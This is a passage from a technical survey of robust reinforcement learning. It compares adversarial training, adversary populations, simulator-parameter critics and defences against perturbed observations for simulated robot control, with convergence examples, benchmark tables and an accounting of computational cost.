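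That neural version adds an adversary to DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. Tessler and colleagues tuned it on Hopper, trying $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2, between 2 and 20 policy updates per adversary update, and three exploration schemes. They trained each configuration on five seeds and tested it for 100 episodes with masses not used in training. The probabilistic version did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15, while the noisy version showed no clear pattern. With the settings chosen on Hopper, both versions beat DDPG on most other MuJoCo tasks, even without disturbances.

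Two further tests suggest that the gains do not come only from solving the stated game. In the first, the probabilistic model performed worse when the adversary received more updates than the policy, although the theory implies that the order of maximisation and minimisation does not matter. The policy also received fewer updates in that test, which may be the reason. In the second, the adversary did not interfere while the robot collected data. The noisy version kept its gains but the probabilistic version did not, so the probabilistic version probably benefited from the extra exploration the adversary caused. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) continues this line of work.

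### Why the two players may not settle

Suppose a robot walks east and applies a constant sideways correction $c$, while the adversary chooses a crosswind $w$ between −1 and 1. The robot's cost is $(c+w)^2$. The worst-case cost is lowest at $c=0$, where it is 1.

If each side fully optimises in its turn, the two cycle forever. Against a wind of 1 the robot chooses −1, then the wind reverses and the cost jumps to 4, so the robot switches to 1. With small gradient steps, the players can instead stop at $c=-1$ and $w=1$, where the cost and both gradients are zero. The policy would then appear in the training curve to have beaten its adversary, although a reversed wind would raise the cost to 4.

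The cycling can happen even in a well-behaved game. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of maximising $y^2-x^2+kxy$ over $x$ while an opponent minimises it over $y$. The equilibrium is at $x=y=0$. Alternating best responses multiply $x$ by $-k^2/4$ in each round, so at $k=3$ its magnitude grows by a factor of 2.25. Simultaneous gradient steps converge at $k=3$ if the step size is below about 0.3.

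Small steps do not solve the stalling problem. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, study the payoff $\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega$, which one player maximises over $\theta$ and the other minimises over $\omega$. The equilibrium is at $(0,0)$, but both gradients also vanish wherever $\theta\omega=0.5$. They prove that gradient dynamics starting with $\theta\omega>0.5$ converge to one of these false solutions. The continuous-time dynamics keep $\theta^2+\omega^2$ constant, so they can't reach the equilibrium unless they start there.

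Their remedy is Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every gradient step:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\nabla_\theta J+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is Gaussian and $\epsilon$ sets the noise level. The adversary takes the same kind of step downhill. The aim is to sample from a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose their parameters at random. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the noisy method moves away from the false solution on average, but the movement can be tiny. From $\theta=\omega\approx0.71$ with a step size of 0.01, their formula gives an expected fall in $\theta\omega$ of about five millionths over two updates.

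On several MuJoCo tasks, Langevin training outperformed existing methods when training and test conditions differed. Langevin training on the ordinary objective also matched or beat standard optimisation of the robust objective, so the noise seems to account for part of the robustness. Tanabe and colleagues point out that the method sometimes did worse than non-robust baselines in the worst case.

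### A case that theory can settle

Zhang, Hu and Başar's *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* studies RARL's alternating scheme on the linear-quadratic problem, a standard test case in control theory with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The state follows $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t$, with control $u=-Kx$ and disturbance $w=-Lx$. The controller minimises the sum of $Qx^2+R_uu^2-R_ww^2$ over time, and the adversary maximises it. The $R_ww^2$ term penalises the adversary for large disturbances, in place of a fixed limit on their size.

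Every point where both gradients vanish is an equilibrium here, so false solutions like the ones above can't occur. But training can still make the system unstable, so that its state grows without limit.

In their one-dimensional example, $A=2.7$, $B=-0.45$, $C=-0.15$, $Q=R_u=1$ and $R_w=2.0736$. A controller with $K=-4.6$ shrinks the undisturbed state to 63% of its size at every step, which looks safe. Yet training an adversary against it drives the system unstable, because the adversary's best payoff has no upper bound. In one dimension, a controller that stabilises the undisturbed system can also withstand the adversary if

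$$\frac{|C|}{\sqrt{R_w}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{Q+R_uK^2}}{1-|A-BK|}<1.$$

The left side is 1.33 at $K=-4.6$ and 0.75 at the equilibrium, where $K\approx-5.50$.

The alternating scheme can fail even when it starts from a controller that meets this condition. At $K=-6.6$ the left side of the condition is 0.95, and 100 updates bring the adversary to $L\approx-2.56$. Training the controller further with $L$ frozen then leads to instability. The controller's cost subtracts the adversary's penalty for disturbing the system, and this penalty grows with the state. The controller can therefore lower its cost by letting the state grow, and the cost falls without limit as the system approaches instability.

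Zhang and colleagues fix this by training the adversary to its optimum before each small natural gradient step on the controller. If the initial controller meets the condition, every later one does too, and the controller converges to the equilibrium at a rate of $1/N$ after $N$ steps. To find a suitable start, they first adjust the controller to reduce the left side of the condition. With this adjustment, even simple one-for-one updates converged from $K=-4.6$.

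*Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* also studies convergence in the linear-quadratic case, using an equivalence between the adversarial game and a risk-sensitive objective. Neither analysis covers neural policies in nonlinear simulators, where engineers have no comparably simple test for a safe starting point.

### Several adversaries at once

In the crosswind example, a second adversary helps. If one blows at 1 and the other at −1, the best response to the pair is the safe correction $c=0$, and neither adversary has a reason to change. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, motivate their method with a similar example. For each episode they choose one of $n$ adversaries at random, and each adversary learns only from its own episodes. The policy's objective is

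$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J(\theta,\phi_i).$$

If every adversary in the population found the true minimum of the agent's return, the average return would equal the return against a single perfect adversary. Using a population therefore doesn't change the stated objective and can help only by improving training. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that they have no compelling theory of why it works.

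The experiments used PPO policies trained on ten seeds. Adversaries added up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. The tests raised friction on some parts of the robot's body and lowered it on others, which the adversaries probably could not imitate. The domain randomisation policies trained on random masses and frictions drawn from the same ranges as the test values. The table shows average rewards on these tests.

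| Task | PPO | One adversary | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The population of adversaries helped greatly in Hopper, modestly in HalfCheetah and hardly at all in Ant. In separate Hopper tests with uniform changes in mass and friction, training against a single adversary did slightly worse than plain PPO, scoring 1,094 against 1,182.

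Domain randomisation was the best method in Hopper and Ant. It failed in HalfCheetah because the chosen friction range, 0.1 to 0.9, led the policy to specialise in slippery ground. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, it became the most robust method there too. The main practical advantage of the adversaries is that the engineer doesn't have to choose such a range.

Vinitsky and colleagues also tested policies against adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against one adversary did well against their own but very badly against the others, as in the crosswind example. Policies trained against three generally still performed well against unfamiliar adversaries. But on the Hopper task, test performance peaked at three adversaries, possibly because the total amount of training was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population had fewer episodes to learn from.

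### A critic over simulator parameters

M2TD3, the algorithm of Tanabe and colleagues, replaces the adversary's policy with a search over simulator parameters $\psi$. Its critic takes $\psi$ as an extra input and learns from the target

$$r_\psi(s,a)+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\mu(s'),\psi\big).$$

The critic's prediction and its target use the same $\psi$, so each prediction is for parameters that stay fixed for the whole episode, as they do for the drone with one unknown payload. Zouitine and colleagues treated M2TD3 as a method whose adversary may change the parameters freely, but Tanabe and colleagues' formulation does not allow this. M2TD3's weak results against slow changes therefore need not come from excessive caution about mid-episode changes.

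M2TD3 takes gradient steps that change the policy to raise the average predicted value and, at the same time, change a candidate parameter setting $\psi$ to lower it. It keeps five candidates, trains the policy against the worst, and replaces any that come too close to another or are rarely the worst. This reduces the risk of training against a local minimum. The average is over stored states collected under many parameter settings, so it may weight states differently from how often the policy would visit them under the worst setting. M2TD3 reduces this mismatch by gradually running more of its training episodes with parameters near the candidates.

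Tanabe and colleagues did ten training runs on each of 19 MuJoCo tasks with one to three uncertain parameters. They tested each policy at ten values per parameter, with 30 episodes at each setting, and took the lowest average return. The table shows this worst-case return for four tasks. M2-DDPG is M2TD3 built on DDPG instead of the stronger TD3. M3DDPG is also built on DDPG, but picks the worst parameter at every step.

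| Task | M2TD3 | M2-DDPG | M3DDPG | RARL with DDPG | Domain randomisation with TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two parameters | 4,130 | 950 | −250 | −1,770 | 1,640 |
| Walker, two parameters | 3,140 | 850 | 390 | 60 | 2,310 |
| Inverted pendulum, one parameter | 822 | 649 | 109 | 153 | 318 |
| Hopper, narrow range | 2,880 | 1,400 | 1,390 | 510 | 3,420 |

M2TD3 had a better worst case than domain randomisation on 13 of the 19 tasks, while domain randomisation had a better average on 13. Domain randomisation also had the better worst case on both tasks with narrow parameter ranges, where training on the average covers the extremes fairly well.

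Comparing M2-DDPG with M3DDPG is the most informative about the choice of uncertainty set because both use the same base algorithm. Assuming fixed parameters gave better worst-case performance on 17 tasks. The tests also kept the parameters fixed, so this result supports matching the adversary to the expected uncertainty, but it doesn't show that slower adversaries are better in general.

RARL scored below M2-DDPG on all 19 tasks. Tanabe and colleagues attribute this to RARL's alternating updates, but they also had to adapt RARL so that its adversary chose parameters instead of applying forces, and replace TRPO with DDPG.

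On the inverted pendulum, M2TD3's worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five, and 907 with ten. The standard errors were around 100, so the benefit of ten over five is uncertain.

### The Taxi comparison

Wang and Zou compared their robust actor-critic with RARL on Taxi, a small grid world in which a cab picks up and delivers a passenger. They adapted RARL so that, with probability $R$, its adversary chooses the next state. This is the adversary in their R-contamination set, so both methods had the same objective. The robust actor-critic reached a much higher worst-case return.

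The result suggests that computing the worst case directly is easier than training an adversary to find it. Wang and Zou's critic finds the lowest-value state by taking a minimum, whereas RARL's adversary has to find it by trial and error.

But this comparison uses one small environment and an adversary adapted by the rival method's developers. They also estimated the worst-case returns with the same robust temporal-difference routine that trains their own critic. The comparison is weak evidence about RARL's original setting, in which the adversary applies forces to a robot and no formula gives the worst case.

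### How strong should the adversary be?

Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the robot from completing its task. Every policy then fails, so training provides little information about which actions are better. This resembles the blindness to success that can affect EPOpt.

In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary DDPG on the inverted pendulum. They suggest that the adversary may have been too strong, or that settings tuned on Hopper did not suit the task. Even with an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the adversary has about a 60% chance of controlling at least three steps in a row at some point in 1,000 steps.

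Researchers often respond by limiting the adversary, as with the cap of 0.25 on actions in the population experiments. Tanabe and colleagues tested a softer version of M2TD3 that gives less weight to the worst case. The softer version had a better worst-case return than the original on nine of the 19 tasks, so optimising a milder objective can sometimes produce a more robust policy. But an adversary that is too weak leaves the policy unprepared for the disturbances it was meant to handle.

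The adversary can also become stronger as the policy improves. In curriculum experiments by Satheesh and colleagues, enlarging the uncertainty set on an adaptive schedule worked better than on a fixed one. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) instead trains the policy on the task first, then fine-tunes it with adversarial training.

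The linear-quadratic results support starting from a capable policy. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the same updates that had destabilised the system converged once the initial controller could withstand the adversary's best response, even though the adversary was no weaker.

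## Training against perturbed observations

A faulty sensor changes what the policy observes but not how the system moves, unlike adversaries that apply forces, replace actions or change simulator parameters. If a drone's altimeter reads two metres too high, the drone may fly into the ground because the policy acts on the false reading, even though the drone's true state still evolves under the nominal dynamics.

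*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this problem as a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). An SA-MDP is an ordinary MDP with an added set $B(s)$ of readings that an adversary may show the policy in state $s$. The adversary picks a reading $\nu(s)\in B(s)$, the policy draws an action from $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$, and the system moves from the true state $s$. In most experiments $B(s)$ is a box, so each coordinate of the reading may differ from its true value by at most a budget $\epsilon$.

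The adversary can only cause actions that the policy would take at some allowed observation, so it cannot affect a policy that ignores its observations. The dynamics the adversary can produce therefore depend on the policy, whereas a robust MDP usually fixes its uncertainty set in advance.

### The adversary's problem and the policy's problem

For a fixed policy, the worst-case values satisfy

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

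The right-hand side is a contraction with factor $\gamma$, so applying it repeatedly converges to these values. Zhang and colleagues show that the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, in which its action is the false reading and its reward is the negative of the policy's. Some stationary, deterministic adversary therefore minimizes the policy's expected return from every state, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for it.

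No such result holds for the policy. In a three-state example with $\gamma=0.99$, the adversary may show the policy any state in place of the true one. One action earns a reward of 1 in the first state, and the other action earns it in the second and third. The best ordinary policy earns 100 from every state, but false readings can make all its choices wrong and reduce its return to 0. Flipping a coin at every step earns 50 from each state, whatever the readings. Always taking the second action earns 100 from the second and third states but 0 from the first. To earn anything in the first state, a policy must take the first action with some probability at every reading, which lowers its reward in the other two, so no stationary policy is best from every state.

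Memory can help a policy cope with perturbed observations. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that a policy facing a fixed adversary is in a partially observable MDP, where past readings and actions carry information about the true state. In a small grid world, an adversary that shifted the observed position by one cell made the ordinary optimal policy walk into a trap repeatedly. A controller with eight memory states earned almost the full reward against the same adversary. However, that adversary had learned to defeat the memoryless policy, so the result does not measure the controller's worst-case performance.

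### Penalising changes in the policy's output

SA-PPO, the 2020 paper's version of PPO, adds a penalty on how much the policy's output can change within $B(s)$. A bound on the lost return motivates it:

$$V^\pi(s)-V^\pi_{\text{worst}}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\max|r|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),$$

where $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total-variation distance. The constant here is a correction by Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. At $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, it is 20,000 instead of the original 19,802. Two returns can then differ by at most 200, so the bound is informative only if no false reading changes the action distribution by 0.01 or more.

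For a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the penalty is

$$\tfrac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big).$$

If the standard deviation is 0.5, a shift of 0.1 in the mean changes the action distribution by about 0.08, which is eight times the largest change for which the bound is useful. The bound explains the choice of penalty but guarantees little about a trained policy.

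The inner maximisation has zero gradient at the true reading, so plain gradient ascent starting there would not move. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the steps, though this may miss the worst reading, or use convex relaxation to compute an upper bound on how much the network's output can change.

In Humanoid, a simulated walking task, the strongest of five attacks with a budget of 0.075 cut PPO's return from 5,271 to 884, but SA-PPO's only from 6,624 to 6,074. Simply training on attacked readings did much worse. In Hopper, a PPO policy trained with attacks at half its steps earned a return of only 174 even when tested without an attack.

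Keeping a policy's actions steady at each step does not always limit the damage over an episode. Suppose a system follows $x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+u_t$, and the controller applies $u_t=-K\hat x_t$, where $\hat x_t$ is a reading of the state that is off by at most $\epsilon$. The penalty is lower for $K=0.3$ than for $K=1.2$, because a false reading changes the action by only a quarter as much. But with $K=0.3$ the errors build up over time, and the adversary can push the state up to $3\epsilon$ from zero, compared with $1.2\epsilon$ for $K=1.2$.

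*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) gives a tighter bound that also depends on the range of the policy's value function. A policy can therefore become more robust by reacting less to its observations or by avoiding situations where some states are far worse than others.

### Learning the adversary

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), from the 2021 paper, accounts for damage over whole episodes. A second network, the adversary, observes the true state and outputs a change to the reading, which the algorithm clips to $B(s)$. The policy and the adversary train in turns, as in RARL, here with PPO. The policy and its value function train on the false readings. One version gives the policy an LSTM, a network with memory.

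The table shows average returns without an attack and under the most damaging of six kinds of attack. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

| Task and budget | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
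| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The negative returns come from learned adversaries that make the robot run backwards. Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA without memory outperforms SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but SA-PPO scores higher on both in their reported results. Memory alone did little to improve robustness, since PPO with an LSTM scored between −886 and 1,259 under attack. Combining all three techniques gave the highest worst-case return on every task, although its lead on Walker2d is far smaller than the variation between episodes.

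ATLA's low score on Ant may be due to a weak adversary, which has to learn how to alter 111 coordinates. A later version, PA-ATLA, simplifies the task by having the adversary choose a harmful action for the robot and then using a gradient step to search for a reading that triggers that action.

### Estimating worst-case values directly

WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) replaces the adversary network with a second critic. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, train this critic on the target

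$$r+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}Q_{\text{worst}}(s',a'),$$

where $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ contains every action the policy would take at some reading in $B(s')$. Convex relaxation gives a range that contains this set. Minimising over a larger set can only lower the result, so exact backups would give a lower bound on the worst-case value. In practice the critic is an approximate network, and for continuous actions 50 gradient steps stand in for the exact minimum, so the estimate can be too high.

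In the earlier ditch example, the worst action is worth 0 beside the ditch and 9 a metre away. If false readings can trigger that action, these are also the worst-case values of the two positions. The critic can learn this difference, but a penalty on output changes could be the same in both places.

The policy's loss favours actions with high worst-case values. It also includes the smoothness penalty, weighted by the gap between the best and worst action values in each state. In the Atari game Pong, this gap is large when the ball is near the paddle.

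In BankHeist, another Atari game, the attacks could change each pixel by up to 3/255 of its range. A standard gradient attack lowered the return of SA-DQN, the deep Q-learning version of the smoothness method, from 1,245 to 1,176, but a learned attack lowered it to 489. WocaR-RL earned 1,214 and 754 under the same two attacks, so its advantage was much larger against the learned attack, which plans ahead. In Pong, the two methods scored almost the same under the learned attack, with 18.7 for SA-DQN and 19.7 for WocaR-RL out of a possible 21.

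Andam and colleagues show why adding the smoothness penalty to other methods tends to help. They bound the gap between ordinary and worst-case return by a WocaR-style term plus the smoothness penalty. They derive a similar bound for RADIAL, which trains on pessimistic action probabilities. They also adjust the penalty's weight during training, raising it when the policy violates a robustness constraint and lowering it otherwise.

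In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou describe another method, Advis, which reweights ordinary episodes by how likely their actions would be under false readings. It needs neither an adversary nor a second critic. The weights can shrink toward zero over long episodes. If each action becomes 1% less likely, a 1,000-step episode keeps a weight of 0.00004. Advis therefore works on shorter windows, which limits how much long-term damage it can measure.

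The same paper tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, compared with 30 to 200 in earlier work. The attacker settings that did the most damage to agents trained with one method often did little to agents trained with another. Earlier comparisons, including those above, may therefore overstate robustness.

### What certified bounds can say about return

For a policy with discrete actions, convex relaxation can prove that no reading in $B(s)$ changes the action in a given state. With a pixel budget of 1/255, it certified every action SA-DQN took in its Pong tests, 98% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. If every action in an episode is certified, the adversary cannot change that episode's return, but this guarantee does not cover episodes with other random starts.

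The return quickly becomes impossible to check as more steps lack certificates. If 525 of 1,000 steps lack one and two actions are possible at each, there are up to $2^{525}$, or about $10^{158}$, action sequences to follow. In continuous control, a certificate only limits how far the action can move. Bounding the lost return would also require a bound on how the dynamics respond to that change.

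Smoothing avoids this search by adding random noise to the readings. *CROP* (2021) uses it to compute lower bounds on the mean and percentiles of the return. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the mean return when one budget limits the total perturbation over an episode. These guarantees cover the return itself, but they apply to the noisy policy, and a shared budget allows little change per step in a long episode. In Hopper, with 11 coordinates and 1,000 steps, a total Euclidean budget of 1 lets an adversary change every coordinate at every step by only about 0.0095, compared with the 0.075 allowed in the experiments above.

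### One budget for every state and sensor

A single $\epsilon$ sets the same error bound for every sensor, even though errors in some sensors do more harm than in others. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, added a constant error of 0.4 to one Hopper coordinate at a time. The PPO policy's return was 3,548 without error, 3,584 with the error in torso angle, and only 415 with the error in torso angular velocity. They also argue that a robot about to fall is more sensitive to errors than a stable one, and that the same $\epsilon$ can be harmless to one policy but disastrous for another. On HalfCheetah, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 reduced PPO's discounted return of 422 by 254, and SA-PPO's return of 349 by only 1.4.

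Their alternative, PD-NUUS, gives each coordinate $i$ its own budget $r_i(s)$, which also varies by state:

$$B_r(s)=\{\hat s:\ |\hat s_i-s_i|\le r_i(s)\ \text{for every } i\}.$$

The user chooses a tolerance $\beta$ for lost discounted return, and the method looks for the largest budgets that keep the worst-case loss within $\beta$. Solving this exactly would require knowing which states the policy visits under every possible attack. Chen and colleagues instead use states from unattacked episodes, penalise attacks that greatly change the action distribution, and approximate the policy's response with a quadratic. The resulting formula gives larger budgets to coordinates that affect the policy less.

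Across 48 combinations of task, training method and tolerance $\beta$, the largest loss under four attackers stayed within $\beta$ in 77% of cases. Some failures were large, such as SA-PPO's loss of 128 on Walker2d with $\beta=40$. Discounting can also hide serious failures. On Hopper with the same tolerance, SA-PPO lost at most 31 points of discounted return, but its total return per episode fell from 3,203 to 1,198.

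These sets describe how much error a policy can tolerate, which may differ from how much its sensors produce. For example, a joint sensor is no more accurate when the robot is about to fall. For training, an engineer could instead set a separate budget for each sensor based on its specifications. Chen and colleagues used PD-NUUS only to evaluate finished policies, and its effect on training is unknown.

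The trade-off described earlier between adversaries that are too strong and too weak also applies to perturbed observations, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. For images, norm-based budgets may miss important changes. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that defences based on diffusion models can withstand even large norm-bounded attacks.

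### Does this training help when the dynamics change?

The theory gives little reason to expect that training against perturbed observations will make a policy robust to changed dynamics. An observation adversary can only cause movements that the nominal model allows for some action, but a heavier torso may cause movements that the model doesn't allow for any action. The smoothness penalty can even make the policy less robust to such changes. In the controller example, suppose the factor 1.2 rises to 1.35. With $K=0.3$, the state grows by 5% each step, while with $K=1.2$ it still shrinks to 15% of its size each step.

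The main evaluations of SA-PPO, ATLA and WocaR-RL attack only the observations, whereas Pinto and colleagues tested their force-trained policies under changed mass and friction. Older work comes closer to testing whether training on perturbed observations helps under changed physics. Mandlekar and colleagues in 2017 and Pattanaik and colleagues in 2018 trained policies on readings altered by gradient attacks and, as Zhang and colleagues note, focused on changed environment parameters. Pattanaik and colleagues reported improved robustness to such changes. Under the strong observation attacks of the 2021 paper, however, their method scored 291 on Hopper and 733 on Walker2d, below plain PPO, although it beat PPO on Ant and HalfCheetah. Robustness to changed physics is therefore poor evidence of robustness to false readings, and the reverse may also be true.

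A real-robot experiment suggests that training with noisy observations can still help with transfer from simulation. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck while varying the simulator's physics and adding noise to the observations. Without the observation noise, the policy succeeded in 25% of 12 real trials. The policy trained with a fixed link mass succeeded in 64% of 22 trials, and the one trained with fixed puck friction in 48% of 27. But a real robot has both imperfect sensors and unfamiliar dynamics, and these trials cannot separate their effects. The training noise was also random, so the result is little evidence about training against a worst-case adversary.

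## Counting the cost in samples and computation

Robust training can need more simulator steps, network updates or complete runs than ordinary training. Extra simulator steps matter more when the simulator is slow. Suppose simulation takes a share $f$ of an ordinary run's time, and resetting the simulator takes no time. Drawing $m$ successors per step instead of one then multiplies the run time by about $1+f(m-1)$. With two successors, this adds 10% to the run time if simulation takes a tenth of the time, and 90% if it takes nine tenths.

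### Extra successors and penalties

Double sampling draws two successors per step, so a run of 3 million training steps needs 6 million simulated transitions. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless reported a training time comparable to PPO's, on a server with RTX 6000 GPUs and Xeon 6248R processors. MuJoCo is fast, and the second successor requires only one more critic evaluation and no extra gradient. With a slow simulator, the second sample could easily double the run time.

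The metric-based penalty needs no extra samples. Hopper's critic has about 5,000 weights, and the algorithm needs to compute their norm only once per batch of 2,048 steps. This takes about as much arithmetic as evaluating the critic at one more state.

The choice of base algorithm made a much larger difference. SAC took at least five times as long to train as PPO because it updates its critics more often.

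Ganguly and colleagues timed the same penalty in their constrained CartPole task on a computer with a Core i7-14700 processor, 32 GB of memory and no GPU.

| Method | Training time (seconds) | Average test reward |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic, not robust | 6,816 | 495 |
| Actor-critic with the penalty | 5,976 | 495 |
| The same, with natural gradient | 7,175 | 495 |
| Robust CRPO | 4,276 | 488 |
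| EPIRC-PGS, a double-loop method | 24,029 | 115 |

The penalised actor-critic finished 12% sooner than the non-robust one. The penalty adds computation, so other differences between the runs must have saved more time than it added. EPIRC-PGS took 3.5 times as long as the non-robust method and failed to learn the task.

*Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) draws extra next states from the nominal simulator and resamples them so that they approximately follow the worst-case dynamics, then trains any ordinary algorithm on the resulting data. The network updates take the same computation as before, so the only added work is in simulation. Unlike RNAC's actor, the policy also trains on the states it would visit in the worst case. In a deterministic simulator, however, the extra draws don't help because they all give the same next state.

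### The EPOpt budget

At EPOpt's published Hopper settings, 200 iterations of 240 episodes with up to 1,000 steps each, a run has 48,000 episodes and up to 48 million steps. Rajeswaran and colleagues discarded episodes only in the second half, so at $\epsilon = 0.1$ the number of episodes that enter a policy update is

$$100\times 240 + 100\times 24 = 26{,}400,$$

or 55% of the total. The share of simulated steps is probably lower, because an episode ends when the robot falls and the worst episodes tend to be short.

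The single-model policy in the same comparison trained on the same number of episodes, so EPOpt needed no extra simulation. However, its gradients were noisier in the second half of training, after the warm-up, because each update used a tenth of the data. Keeping 240 episodes in every update would require 2,400 episodes per iteration in that half, bringing the total to 264,000, or 5.5 times the original number.

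An engineer could use this larger budget to run ten episodes on each of the 240 models and keep the episodes from the worst 24. Each update would again have 240 episodes, and averaging ten returns per model would rank the models more accurately. But the data would still come from only 24 models, so the gradients would be noisier than with 240 different ones.

Rajeswaran and colleagues ran the episodes in parallel on six CPUs, with up to 8 million steps per CPU. If each CPU ran 5,000 steps per second, simulation would take about 27 minutes for the published budget and 2.4 hours for the larger one.

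### Additional simulators and adversaries

Training on several simulators does not have to add any steps. Zhou and colleagues also trained a soft-robust version of PPO on the nominal Hopper and three altered ones, giving the nominal model 85% of the weight. It took about as long to train as PPO. Domain randomisation also adds little computation, since it only draws new parameters at the start of each episode. Robust MPO needs more samples, because with $K$ simulators every backup uses $K$ transitions instead of one.

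RARL adds a second policy network, the adversary, which needs its own training data. If the adversary trains on as many episodes as the policy does, the run needs twice as many episodes for the same number of policy updates. Tanabe and colleagues point out that RARL's critic does not take the uncertain parameter as an input, so its value estimates go out of date whenever the adversary changes. M2TD3's critic avoids this by taking the parameter as an input, which adds a few weights, but M2TD3 also has to update its five candidate settings of the parameter.

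The extra samples and computation needed to train an adversary do not always produce a more robust policy. In the benchmark *RRLS* (2024), domain randomisation had a better worst-case return than RARL on every task except HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker.

Zouitine and colleagues trained every agent for 5 million steps, with ten seeds per method. Each run uses about a tenth as many steps as a full EPOpt run. But TD3-based methods such as M2TD3 reuse stored transitions for many network updates, so the reduction in computation is not necessarily tenfold. Comparing methods at equal step counts also leaves out the computation used to update the adversary.

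### Extra networks and inner searches

The training times given earlier for DR-SAC and RFQI come from a computer with a Core i7-6850K processor and one GTX 1080 Ti GPU. Cui and colleagues report that DR-SAC takes up to 2.6 times as long to train as its non-robust counterpart, and RFQI at least 11.3 times as long. RFQI's training is hard to shorten by reducing its 1,000 inner gradient steps, because doing so made its performance fall sharply even without perturbations.

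Double-loop methods search for the worst model before every policy update. For common uncertainty sets, the value-iteration version of the method by Wang and colleagues solves a convex optimisation problem for every state-action pair in every sweep. With 100 states and 20 actions, each sweep involves 2,000 problems. At $\gamma = 0.99$, cutting the initial error to a hundredth would take about 460 sweeps, or 920,000 problems. If each problem took one millisecond, a single policy update would take about 15 minutes. Starting from the previous update's values would reduce the number of sweeps, and the closed forms for p-norm balls avoid the need to solve these problems.

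Ganguly and colleagues also timed RNPG, their method for small tabular problems, against EPIRC-PGS. EPIRC-PGS runs a binary search over limits on the objective, with a policy-gradient loop for each limit. The table gives running times in seconds on the same i7-14700 computer at $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Problem | RNPG | EPIRC-PGS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| River swim | 49 | 229 | 4.7 |
| Garnet | 78 | 316 | 4.0 |
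| Frozen lake | 160 | 561 | 3.5 |
| Garbage collection | 177 | 400 | 2.3 |

These ratios compare two robust methods, so they do not show how much computation robustness adds. Both methods made 1,000 policy updates, so the ratios compare the time per update, not the number of updates each method needs. The slowest EPIRC-PGS run, at $\gamma = 0.995$, took 5.8 times as long as RNPG, although Ganguly and colleagues put the Garnet speedup at nearly eightfold in one place.

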